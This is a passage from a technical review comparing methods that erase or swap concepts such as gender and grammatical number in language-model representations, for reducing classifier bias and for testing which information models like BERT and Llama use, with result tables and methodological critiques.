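The researchers tested MANCE++ on 39 combinations of language model and concept, and on 80 image tasks. After each edit, they trained a fresh probe and measured how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common value. They also set limits on how much accuracy a probe for another concept could lose, such as profession when they erased gender. The most relevant comparison is with a version that moves freely through the whole space. The table gives the results for the language models.

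| Accuracy the other concept may lose | Edit | Combinations within the limit | Remaining accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | MANCE++ | 33 of 39 | 1.6 points |
| 1 point | Unconstrained | 20 of 39 | 5.7 points |
| 3 points | MANCE++ | 37 of 39 | 0.0 points |
| 3 points | Unconstrained | 30 of 39 | 9.8 points |

Avitan and colleagues attribute the difference to the manifold. But the unconstrained version also has no limit on how far each vector may move, and it uses one step size for all vectors. Some of the improvement could come from adjusting the step to each text. Testing a version with that limit but without the restriction on directions would separate the two effects.

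All of these experiments concern erasure. Avitan and colleagues expect the same principle to apply to steering, but they tested neither steering nor swaps. Swaps may be difficult because the edited vector has to end up among the vectors of real texts with the target value. If biographies with "he" and biographies with "she" form separate clusters, a path of small steps along natural directions might never get from one to the other. A swap has a clearer goal than erasure, though, because one can compare the result with the vector of a rewritten text, while usually no text corresponds to a biography with its gender erased.

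*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on a language model's internal vectors and uses it to keep steered vectors close to natural ones. The same correction could be applied after a swap, but it might undo part of the swap or change other details. The result would therefore still need testing against rewritten texts.

### When the rewritten text is a poor reference

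Most of these tests treat the rewritten text as the truth, but rewriting can go wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues made counterfactual biographies by exchanging gendered words. Lemberger and Saillenfest call these counterfactuals flawed because other details that correlate with gender stay the same. If "he lives with his wife" becomes "she lives with her wife", the rewrite also changes the person's apparent sexual orientation. Changing "wife" to "husband" would avoid that but change the spouse.

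Leaving the career and hobbies unchanged in the rewritten text is a mistake only when testing a total swap. A total swap that differs from the rewritten text might therefore be more accurate.

Toker and colleagues make a related criticism of CEBaB. People who edit a review follow their own idea of what should change, and language models are good at imitating such edits. This is why, in earlier work on CEBaB, explanations based on language models' edits did better than matching. On LIBERTy, where a known causal model determines what changes, matching did better. The best method had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for the edits.

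LIBERTy's counterfactuals are not perfect either. Human readers could find or infer only 84.7% of the intended concept values in the job applications, compared with 100% in the descriptions of symptoms. In one example, an interview with a male nurse called James becomes an interview with a woman labeled only "Nurse" in the transcript. A classifier's output might change because the name is missing, and the benchmark would count that change as an effect of gender.

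Agreement between a swap and an imperfect rewrite can still be useful. Lemberger and Saillenfest looked for pairs of occupations in which swapping the gender corrected a classifier's mistake. For example, the classifier had mistaken 38.46% of the male interior designers it recognised after the swap for architects before the swap. The swap recovered eight of the ten pairs that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found with rewritten biographies. That supports using swaps to find biases worth investigating, though two methods fitted to or tested on the same biographies may share some errors.

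To check the reference, two people can independently rewrite the same hundred texts under the same written rules. The difference between the classifier's predictions on their two versions shows how precisely the rules define the counterfactual. If the predictions after a swap differ from those on each version by no more than this, these texts can't show that the swap is wrong.

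## Swapping or erasing to reduce bias in a classifier

An occupation classifier may recognise male surgeons more often than female ones because it learned from vectors in which gender and profession are correlated. Researchers have used swaps to weaken this link in three ways. Singh and colleagues swap the men's biographies to female, leave the women's unchanged, and train the classifier on the result, so that every biography has the same gender value. Lemberger and Saillenfest add swapped vectors to the training set, so that each biography appears once with each gender and with the same occupation label both times. Avitan and colleagues decode the swapped vectors into text and add that text to the training set.

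Mapping every text to one gender is a form of erasure, because gender no longer varies in the data. Saillenfest shows the exact connection using MUtE. The first half of its swap maps men's and women's vectors to a shared distribution, and stopping there erases gender. To make every vector female, the second half applies the inverse of the women's map. This step is the same for every text and loses no information, so the all-female vectors contain exactly the same information as the erased ones. Adding swapped vectors or decoded texts instead keeps both genders in the data, and the classifier has to learn that gender doesn't change the answer.

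A classifier trained on all-female vectors also needs female vectors as input when it is in use, so the system has to predict each new person's gender and swap men's vectors for female ones. The other two approaches need gender labels only during training.

### Mapping every biography to female

Singh and colleagues used three language models to compute vectors for the biographies in *Bias in Bios*, edited the vectors, and trained a logistic regression to predict occupation from them. The table gives the accuracy and the TPR gap, which is the difference between the genders in how often the classifier correctly identifies an occupation, taken as a root mean square over the 28 occupations.

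| Edit | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama 2: gap | Llama 2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.799 | 0.168 | 0.676 | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.795 |
| Mean shift | 0.141 | 0.797 | 0.094 | 0.670 | 0.139 | 0.797 |
| MiMiC | 0.093 | 0.785 | 0.070 | 0.660 | 0.085 | 0.783 |

MiMiC reduced the gap by 40% for BERT, 58% for GPT-2 and 41% for Llama 2, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. Singh and colleagues also tried a post-processing method based on optimal transport, which did worse than MiMiC on both measures for BERT and GPT-2 and didn't converge for Llama 2. They report only the combined gap, so it is unclear which occupations improved.

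LEACE and the mean shift get almost the same scores because both give men and women the same mean representation. This stops a linear classifier from predicting gender, but the TPR gap compares men and women within a profession, where the means can still differ.

Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the second is 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, the group means differ by (1, 0.6). The mean shift subtracts this difference from every man. This puts male surgeons at 0.4 and male nurses at −0.6 on the second coordinate, while female surgeons stay at 1 and female nurses at 0. A retrained classifier could still separate the professions with a threshold of 0.2, but male surgeons would be much closer to it than female surgeons, so with some noise the classifier would miss more of the male surgeons. LEACE leads to the same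 result. After it removes the direction (1, 0.6), a linear classifier can only use the second coordinate minus 0.6 times the first, which is again 0.4 for male surgeons and −0.6 for male nurses.

MiMiC would make the same shift in this example, since the two groups have the same covariance. It differs from the mean shift only in also matching covariances, so its advantage in the experiment must come from cases where the covariances differ. A difference in spread can produce a gap even when the means are equal. Suppose a classifier's scores for male and female surgeons both average 1 above the cut-off, with a standard deviation of 1 for men and 2 for women. If the scores are normally distributed, the classifier recognises 84% of the men but only 69% of the women. MiMiC reduces such differences, but it matches the covariance over all occupations together, so the spreads within any one occupation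 may still differ.

### Bias by neighbours

MiMiC and the mean shift also differ in how far they reduce bias by neighbours, the tendency of texts to lie close to others with the same concept value even when no linear classifier can predict it. Singh and colleagues measure this bias as the difference between two average squared distances, one between two source texts and the other between a source text and a target text. MiMiC makes these average distances equal. In the two-dimensional example used to compare the swap formulas, LEACE and the mean shift each reduce the difference only from 7 to 3. Making the means equal leaves the difference between the groups' total variances, which only MiMiC removes.

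Singh and colleagues also took 1,000 biographies and counted how many of each one's nearest neighbours had the same gender. With 128 neighbours, the share after MiMiC was about 52%, and MiMiC did better than the mean shift. They call 52% the chance level because 52% of the biographies are about men. But chance is closer to 50%, since a man's neighbour would match by chance 52% of the time and a woman's 48%. The biographies may therefore still cluster slightly by gender.

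### When the group almost determines the label

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues controlled how strongly the group correlated with the label. The task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the two groups were African-American English (AAE) and Standard American English. Each dataset had equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and of each sentiment, but the share of AAE tweets that were positive varied across datasets from 50% to 95%. They mapped the Llama 2 vectors of the Standard American English tweets to AAE.

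| AAE tweets that are positive | Gap: no edit | Gap: mean shift | Gap: MiMiC | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: mean shift | Accuracy: MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.838 |
| 65% | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.866 | 0.812 | 0.804 |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.907 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different accuracies for what appears to be the same experiment, including 75.9% without an edit in the 50% dataset, but it also reports a large drop at 95%.

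The mean shift produced a smaller gap than MiMiC in seven of the ten datasets, so matching covariances didn't help here, and MiMiC's advantage on biographies may not carry over to other data. Up to 90%, the maps almost completely removed the link between bias in the data and bias in the classifier, but the gap rises again at 95%, although Singh and colleagues say the link was completely removed.

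The loss of accuracy is more serious. Some loss is desirable, because in the 95% dataset a classifier can be right 95% of the time using only the dialect. But accuracy fell to 0.647, far below the 0.845 that the classifier reached when dialect was no help. The maps must therefore have removed information about sentiment too.

For example, suppose one coordinate is 1 for positive tweets and 0 for negative ones. In the 95% dataset, its mean is 0.95 for AAE and 0.05 for Standard American English, so the mean shift adds 0.9 to every Standard American English tweet. Most negative tweets are in Standard American English and move from 0 to 0.9. Most positive tweets are in AAE and stay at 1, so the classifier can hardly distinguish them from the negative ones.

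### Adding swapped vectors to the training set

Lemberger and Saillenfest used their regression swap to compute one swapped vector for each of the 255,710 biographies in their training set, and trained a linear classifier on the original and swapped vectors together. They compared it with a classifier trained on the original vectors alone and with one trained on vectors from which they had linearly erased gender. They report the gap as an average weighted by occupation size, so it is not comparable with the root mean squares above.

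| Training vectors | Accuracy | Weighted TPR gap | Correlation between gap and share of women | Effect of swapping gender on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 79.32% | 0.070 | 0.81 | 0.088 |
| Gender erased | 79.13% | 0.059 | 0.66 | 0.000 |
| Originals and swapped | 79.10% | 0.060 | 0.69 | 0.003 |

The fourth column shows whether the classifier favours women in occupations where most people are women. For every ten percentage points more women in an occupation, the original classifier's gap was about 5 points further in women's favour. Erasure reduced this to 3.2 points, and adding swapped vectors reduced it to 3.6.

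It makes sense that the two approaches give nearly the same result. The regression swap changes only the part of the vector that lies along the line between the group means. When the training set contains both versions of each biography, labeled with the same occupation, that part does little to help a linear classifier predict occupation, so it should get little weight. Erasure deletes that part. Lemberger and Saillenfest point out that adding swapped vectors doesn't remove information from the vectors, but it does roughly double the training set.

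The last column is a weak test of fairness. Erasure scores zero by construction, because the classifier can no longer use the part of the representation that the swap changes. Yet 84% of the original gap remained after erasure, so most of it must come from something else, such as other differences between the biographies of men and women in the same occupation. An audit that only checks whether a classifier reacts to swapped representations can therefore miss one that treats the two groups differently.

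Adding MiMiC vectors might remove more of the gap, since MiMiC changes more than this one direction, but none of these studies tried it. One could also fit the swap separately within each occupation, since the training texts already have occupation labels, but Lemberger and Saillenfest don't describe trying this. Using a separate swap for each occupation is impossible when mapping new texts to one value, because the classifier has to predict their occupation.

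### Adding decoded texts

A classifier that reads text rather than fixed vectors needs extra training texts. Avitan and colleagues decoded their edited vectors into text, labeled each text with the occupation from the original biography, and trained an occupation classifier on top of RoBERTa, another language model.

| Training texts | Accuracy | F1 | TPR gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.42 | 79.63 | 14.27 |
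| Unedited reconstructions only | 81.52 | 72.08 | 13.69 |
| Originals with gender words removed | 85.33 | 77.75 | 11.22 |
| Originals and LEACE texts | 86.59 | 81.80 | 12.95 |
| Originals and MiMiC texts | 86.12 | 80.92 | 12.13 |
| Originals and MiMiC+ texts | 85.76 | 80.31 | 10.59 |

The paper concludes that adding the decoded texts makes the classifier fairer than removing gender words does. This holds only for MiMiC+, which pushes texts past the target group's mean, and even that result is uncertain. The paper reports a spread of 0.01 for the MiMiC+ gap over three runs, without a unit. If this is a fraction, it equals 1 point, which is more than the 0.63 points by which MiMiC+ beats removing the words.

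It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from swapping gender. Adding decoded texts gives the classifier about twice as many examples, and the decoder's paraphrases might help it generalise. Adding unedited reconstructions to the originals would separate these effects, but that experiment is missing. The LEACE texts had the highest accuracy and F1, which suggests that extra text helps regardless of the edit. However, they aren't a neutral control for the gap, because most of them read as male, so many women's biographies got a partly male version.

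Another missing comparison is with biographies in which a program replaces the names and pronouns with those of the other gender. These would also show the classifier each career with both genders, but without the decoder's mistakes.

### Stereotypes in the extra training data

The success of MiMiC+ is surprising because its texts often contain stereotypes. In one case, it turned a doctor into a nurse. The added text keeps the original occupation label, so the classifier would learn to label a registered nurse as a physician. A few such examples might reduce bias by teaching the classifier not to infer occupation from stereotypically feminine details. But they are also mislabeled, which may be why MiMiC+ had the lowest accuracy of the three edits.

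The TPR gap doesn't show which of these explanations is right. One could test them by training only on decoded texts whose original occupation is still recognisable to an independent reader, or to a classifier trained on gender-balanced data. If the gap stayed small, that would suggest the stereotypes weren't needed to reduce it.

Stereotypes are harder to notice when every text is mapped to one value, because nobody reads the result. Singh and colleagues warn that shifting vectors in one direction may accidentally reinforce existing biases. They mapped men to women for convenience, and say the choice of direction made little difference in preliminary experiments.

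### Guessing the gender of new people

The classifier that Singh and colleagues used to guess gender misclassified 3.2% of biographies. If the errors were random and equally common in both groups, 3.2% of the men would stay where they were and 3.2% of the women would move too far, so the mean shift would leave 6.4% of the original difference between the two groups' means.

The system's errors in guessing gender are probably not random. A woman whose biography resembles those of men is more likely to be mistaken for a man, and the system would then push her vector further in the female direction. The occupation classifier may already have worked badly for women like her. An audit should therefore report the classifier's accuracy separately for people whose gender the system guessed wrong.

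MUtE has the same problem. Saillenfest fits its maps with the true labels but applies them according to predicted labels, and shows mathematically that wrong predictions limit how closely the groups can match.

LEACE avoids the problem because it applies the same formula to everyone. A method that does this may also be able to provide some of MiMiC's benefit. In MANCE++, Avitan and colleagues remove from every vector up to two of the directions in which the groups' covariances differ most, a step they credit to Singh and colleagues. They present it as a step in erasure and measure how well probes can still predict the concept, so their results don't show whether it would reduce the TPR gap as much as MiMiC does.

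### Stronger forms of erasure

All three studies of swaps use a linear erasure method for comparison. Newer erasure methods remove more of the concept, or less of the other information, and could do better against swapping.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) addresses the damage to the task seen in the dialect experiment. Its method, SPLINCE, linearly erases the concept while leaving the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. Among the projections that do both, it chooses the one that changes the vectors least. When occupation and gender were strongly correlated in *Bias in Bios*, SPLINCE tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier methods, both on average and for the worst-served group.

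This advantage depends on whether and how the model is retrained after the edit. For a concept with two values, LEACE and SPLINCE delete the same direction and differ only in how they rearrange the rest of the vector. A linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights can compensate for this difference, so both methods lead to the same predictions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that the results of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.003 between the two methods in its main setting and 0.009 in another. SPLINCE is more useful when the classifier is retrained with such a penalty, or when the vectors inside a model are edited and the model is not retrained.

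Nonlinear erasure is meant to hide the concept from any classifier. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection that makes the two groups' whole distributions as similar as possible. They describe this as a much stronger requirement than matching means and variances. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer hides the concept better but loses more of the other information. As with LEACE, the projection is the same for every text and needs no gender label once fitted.

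*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports larger reductions in the gap than MiMiC achieved. On *Bias in Bios*, its erasure method lowered the root mean square gap from 0.157 to 0.046 for BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 for DeepSeek. MiMiC lowered the gap for BERT from 0.155 to 0.093. The two papers may have used different classifiers and training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no reason to think that swapping works better than the best erasure method.

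Obliviator has the same trade-off when group and label are correlated. Its tests on tweets varied how strongly race (as indicated by dialect) was correlated with sentiment, and stopped the erasure at different points. The table shows the results when a classifier could still predict race with 55% accuracy.

| Strength of the link | Gap before | Gap after | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
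|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 0.136 | 0.091 | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 0.241 | 0.105 | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 0.321 | 0.092 | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 0.382 | 0.092 | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Other methods can therefore lose accuracy too, as swaps do. If the labels are distributed differently between two groups, any method that makes the groups look alike will also remove some of the information that distinguishes the labels.

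Some applications should keep part of the concept. A language model should use "she" for Marie Curie, but it shouldn't assume that a nurse is a woman. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) compare prompts about stereotyped professions with prompts about words such as "king" and "queen". They edit the model's weights to remove directions linked to the stereotypes, except those linked almost entirely to factual gender.

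They then measured how strongly each kind of cue affected the model's choice between "he" and "she". In Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the effect of stereotypes fell from 0.244 to 0.119 and that of factual gender from 0.322 to 0.206. Without the protection for factual gender, the effects fell to 0.098 and 0.159. The protection preserves more of the factual effect but leaves slightly more stereotyping, and about a third of the factual effect is still lost. The tests covered text generation and translation, not occupation classifiers.

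None of these papers reports a direct comparison with a swap on classifier bias. In published results, MiMiC can beat linear erasure on biographies, but how it compares with SPLINCE or nonlinear erasure on the same vectors is unknown.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether one can retrain the classifier, and whether the system may guess people's gender.

- For a linear classifier that one can retrain, start with LEACE. It is quick to fit, needs no labels for new texts, and cost at most 0.6 points of accuracy in Singh and colleagues' experiments. If the classifier penalises large weights or can't be retrained, try SPLINCE as well.
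- If the gap is still too large and guessing gender is acceptable, try mapping every text to one value with MiMiC. Compare it with the mean shift, which did as well on the tweets.
- If guessing gender isn't acceptable, nonlinear erasure is the more promising option. Adding swapped vectors to the training set also avoids the guess, but so far it has worked no better than linear erasure.
- For a classifier that reads text, first remove the gender words or exchange them with a program. Use decoded texts only if they do better than both of these and better than adding unedited reconstructions.
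- If the group nearly determines the label, collect or reweight data to weaken the link before editing anything. When adding swapped vectors, fit the swap separately for each label.
- For a text generator that has to get people's pronouns right, use a method that protects factual gender.

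## Swapping or erasing to find what a model uses

Testing whether a model already uses a concept requires leaving its weights unchanged, whereas an engineer trying to reduce bias can retrain a classifier on the edited vectors. The experimenter runs the model up to some layer, edits the concept in the vector there, and runs the remaining layers on the edited vector. If the output changes more than it does after an unrelated edit of similar size, the later layers probably use the concept.

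In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". If we erase the number of the subject, a model that uses it should choose between the two verb forms less reliably. If we successfully swap the number from singular to plural, the model should choose "lock" nearly every time. The swap makes the more specific prediction, because general damage to the vector would push the model towards guessing.

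### Erasing grammar from BERT

*Amnesic Probing* used INLP to erase six grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so it was right about 94% of the time before any edit. Dependency labels give each word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest value | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
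|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column is a control that removes the same number of random directions. It shows that the drop to 7.1% for dependency labels means little, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the vector. The gap for coarse part-of-speech tags is better evidence. It also appeared when BERT had to fill in a hidden word. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3% after erasure, but only to 54.6% after random removal.

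As a second control, the researchers restored the erased information by attaching a learned vector for the correct label to each erased representation and retraining the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%. INLP had evidently removed other information along with the dependency labels.

Erasing phrase boundaries from the last layer did no harm, although a probe can read them there fairly well. This shows only that the computation after that layer doesn't need them. When words were masked, erasing phrase starts did the most damage in layers 5 and 7, and erasing phrase ends did the most in layer 6.

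Erasing a concept gives little basis for predicting how the output should change. After the researchers removed the part-of-speech tags, BERT often put nouns and verbs where short grammatical words belonged, for example replacing "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". That makes sense in hindsight, but the test gave grounds to predict only that BERT would do worse.

Later layers can also rebuild an erased property, because INLP removes only the information that a linear probe can use. When BERT's input words were not masked, erasing coarse part-of-speech tags from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes in later layers by only 6 to 13 points. If an early erasure has little effect, the model may therefore still use the property after recovering it in later layers.

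### The size of the effect depends on the erasure method

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these experiments with more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, which runs from the mean representation of all other labels to the mean representation of that label. The table shows word accuracy after erasure, with the random control in brackets.

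| Erasure method | Dependency labels | Fine part-of-speech tags | Coarse part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses those two. Mean projection and LEACE passed this control for all three, but their effects were much smaller. Erasing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 85 points with INLP and by 7 with LEACE, so most of the drop with INLP came from the method itself.

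The control is also easier to pass with these methods. They remove between 12 and 45 directions, and a random direction contains on average only 1/768 of the variance in the vectors. The directions between label means probably contain more, so part of the gap could come from how much variance the edit removed rather than what kind. A stricter control would remove directions with as much variance as the erased ones.

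### Swapping the boundary of a relative clause

In the 2021 study that introduced AlterRep, Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose a verb. In "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the clause "that the officers love", so it should agree with "skater" and be "is". If BERT took the verb to be inside the clause, the verb should instead agree with "officers" and be "are".

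Changing the representation to encode that the verb is inside the relative clause should therefore raise the probability of the wrong verb form, and changing it to encode that the verb is outside should lower it. Neither edit should have an effect when the two nouns are both singular or both plural, or when there is no relative clause.

To find the directions for the swap, the researchers trained INLP classifiers to recognise words inside relative clauses. They used matched sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". "Book" is inside a relative clause only in the first sentence, so the classifiers couldn't rely on the word itself. All the verbs were in the past tense, which rarely shows grammatical number in English, so the classifiers were unlikely to learn number by accident.

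They then edited the vector of the missing verb, one layer at a time, and measured the error as the wrong form's share of the probability that BERT gave to "is" and "are". Before the edit, the error averaged 8% in sentences whose nouns differed in number. Encoding "inside" raised it by up to 14 percentage points (in layer 7 of 12). Encoding "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points (in layer 6), a change within the margin of error. Because an error of 8% leaves little room to improve, the researchers also tested the sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb separately. In those sentences, the error fell by up to 16 points, and the edit corrected BERT's choice in up to 30% of cases.

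The rise of 14 points would be weak evidence on its own, since damage to the vector could also raise the error. But damage should also raise the error in sentences without a relative clause, and the error in those sentences did not change significantly. Edits along ten sets of random directions caused only small changes that matched none of the predictions. The fall of 16 points is harder to interpret. The researchers chose those sentences because BERT got them wrong, so almost any disturbance might lower the error, and the fair comparison is with random edits on the same sentences.

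Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. BERT therefore seems to represent the boundary partly in a way that is shared across clause types. A study using erasure could test this too, but its only evidence would be how much damage the erasure did.

A probe detected the boundary with over 90% accuracy in every layer, but the swap had the predicted effects only in layers 5 to 8. Ravfogel and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the results in the other layers, because AlterRep changes only what linear classifiers find, and the later layers are nonlinear.

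### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Before looking at the model's output, one can check whether an edit changed the concept and nothing else. Canby and colleagues do this with validation probes trained on separate, unedited texts. They compare the probes' predictions using the total variation distance, $\delta(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

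Completeness measures how close the edited vector comes to the intended result. Let $\hat p$ be the probe's distribution over the $k$ concept values after the edit. After a swap, all the probability should be on the target value, a distribution written $p^*$. After an erasure, it should be spread evenly, a distribution written $u$:

$$c_{\text{swap}} = 1 - \delta(\hat p, p^*), \qquad c_{\text{erase}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat p, u).$$

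For a swap, completeness is the probability the probe gives to the target value. For an erasure with two values, it is $1 - 2\,|\hat p_1 - \tfrac12|$. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, a swap to plural scores 0.9 and an erasure scores 0.2.

Selectivity compares the probe's distributions for a different concept before and after the edit, $p_o$ and $\hat p_o$. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the average completeness $C$ and the average selectivity $S$:

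$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat p_o, p_o)}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{2CS}{C+S},$$

where $m$ is the largest distance possible from $p_o$. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but the harmonic mean keeps its reliability low because its completeness is close to zero.

Canby and colleagues edited the grammatical number of the subject in Wikipedia sentences like the one about the boy with the keys. The other concept was the number of the noun just before the verb, which is "keys" in that example. The table gives each method's scores in BERT's last layer at the strength where the method was most reliable. RLACE is another linear erasure method, which finds the directions to remove by training a projection and a classifier against each other.

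| Edit | Kind | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Fast gradient sign method | Gradient-based swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient-based swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Projected gradient descent | Gradient-based swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

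AlterRep was more reliable than the gradient-based swaps only in layers 10 to 12. Gradient-based swaps in layer 4 had the best scores of any method in any layer, and the erasure methods came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its early and middle layers. If the same is true of clause boundaries, AlterRep could have missed uses of them in those layers.

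Selectivity here measures an edit's effect on only one other concept. The edit could destroy the sentence's tense or topic and still score well, so a selectivity of 0.72 does not estimate how much of the vector the edit preserved.

### Why erasure scored so low

INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers, so the difference between 0.33 and 1.00 is surprising. Canby and colleagues attribute it to whether the edited vectors could correspond to real text. Swapping the grammatical number in "the boy with the keys" gives a vector that corresponds to "the boys with the keys". But English has no version of "boy" without a number, so no text corresponds to the erased vector. The validation probes were trained only on vectors of real texts, so they have no basis for classifying erased ones.

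The scores are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem, because the two kinds of edit have different targets. About 70% of the subjects in the test sentences are singular, and the validation probes' training data kept the natural proportions. A well-calibrated probe with no information about number should therefore assign "singular" a probability of about 0.7, for which the formula gives a completeness of only 0.60. With INLP's selectivity, the reliability would be 0.68, below AlterRep's but above that of every gradient-based swap.

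Canby and colleagues defend the even target on the grounds that the probes never train on erased vectors, so there is no reason to expect them to predict the natural proportions. But the same fact gives no reason to expect 50–50 predictions either.

A completeness score of 0.33 doesn't show that information about number remains. If the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.835 for every sentence after erasure, completeness is 0.33 even though the probe's answers no longer distinguish singular subjects from plural ones. A sound test of erasure would compare the probe's answers for the two groups, or train a new probe on the erased vectors.

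Swaps also have an easier target than erasures. An erasure has to land on exactly 0.5, and missing in either direction counts against it, but a swap isn't penalized for going too far. The probe identifies the subject's number correctly in 99.4% of unedited sentences. Even if it gave every correct answer a probability of 1, real plural sentences would average at most about 0.997 on "plural". AlterRep's average rounds to 1.0000, so the probe scores its vectors as slightly more plural than those of real plural sentences.

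The main results also use a small neural network as the probe, while INLP and RLACE are designed to defeat only linear probes. With linear validation probes, both erasure methods had higher completeness and lower selectivity, but the ranking of methods by reliability did not change. Nonlinear information therefore explains at most part of the gap. INLP may also have left linear information behind, because its most reliable setting removed only eight directions.

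Comparing swapping and erasing by their effect on BERT's choices is no fairer. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time at most strengths. Even perfect erasure couldn't do that, because a model without information about grammatical number would still be right half the time if it chose at random, and about 70% of the time if it always chose the singular.

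The problem of unfamiliar vectors remains even if we discard the completeness scores, because BERT's later layers were not trained on erased vectors either. If BERT predicts "locks" after an erasure, it may still have the subject's number or may be treating an unfamiliar vector as singular. A swap that produces realistic vectors avoids this ambiguity, which is a good reason to prefer it for finding what a model uses.

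That reason is stronger for some concepts than for others. "The sheep by the gate" could refer to one sheep or several, and BERT computes an ordinary vector for it. Such phrases could provide a reference for erasing grammatical number, because one could compare a probe's answers on them with its answers on erased vectors. Similarly, many restaurant reviews don't mention the food, so they could provide a reference for erasing information about food.

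Sometimes the absence of a concept is the normal state, as in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026). The experiments use descriptions of objects in boxes, followed by operations such as removing one. Erasing the sign that an object had been removed should make the model list that object again without affecting the others. This worked when the researchers edited the vector at the object's name, but not the one at the box's label. They could predict the direction of the change because "not removed" is a state that ordinary texts describe.

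### Larger models

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B Instruct and the much smaller Pythia 70M. They compared AlterRep and two gradient-based swaps with a new method, HDMI (Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention), which computes the edit without a probe. To change "is" to "are", HDMI follows the gradient that raises the model's score for "are" and lowers its score for "is".

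The table shows completeness, selectivity and reliability, in that order, on Wikipedia sentences from the dataset that Canby and colleagues used.

| Edit | Llama 3 8B | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94, 0.81, **0.87** | 0.93, 0.85, **0.89** |
| AlterRep | 0.95, 0.65, **0.77** | 1.00, 0.32, **0.49** |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.58, 0.33, **0.42** | 0.44, 1.00, **0.61** |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.54, 0.41, **0.47** | 0.71, 0.53, **0.61** |

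The last row is uncertain for Pythia because the paper's appendix repeats the Llama figures there. AlterRep's advantage over gradient-based swaps in the last layer also holds for Llama but not for Pythia, where AlterRep changed the other concept much more. HDMI also did best or tied for best on most of a further set of grammatical tests. One exception was a test involving words such as "what" that stand for something missing later in the sentence, where HDMI's reliability on Llama was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for the fast gradient sign method.

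In many of those further tests, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1. These perfect scores are probably uninformative. The other concept was the type of preposition near the verb, which would always be "none" in sentences without prepositions, so a probe could learn to answer "none" for any vector.

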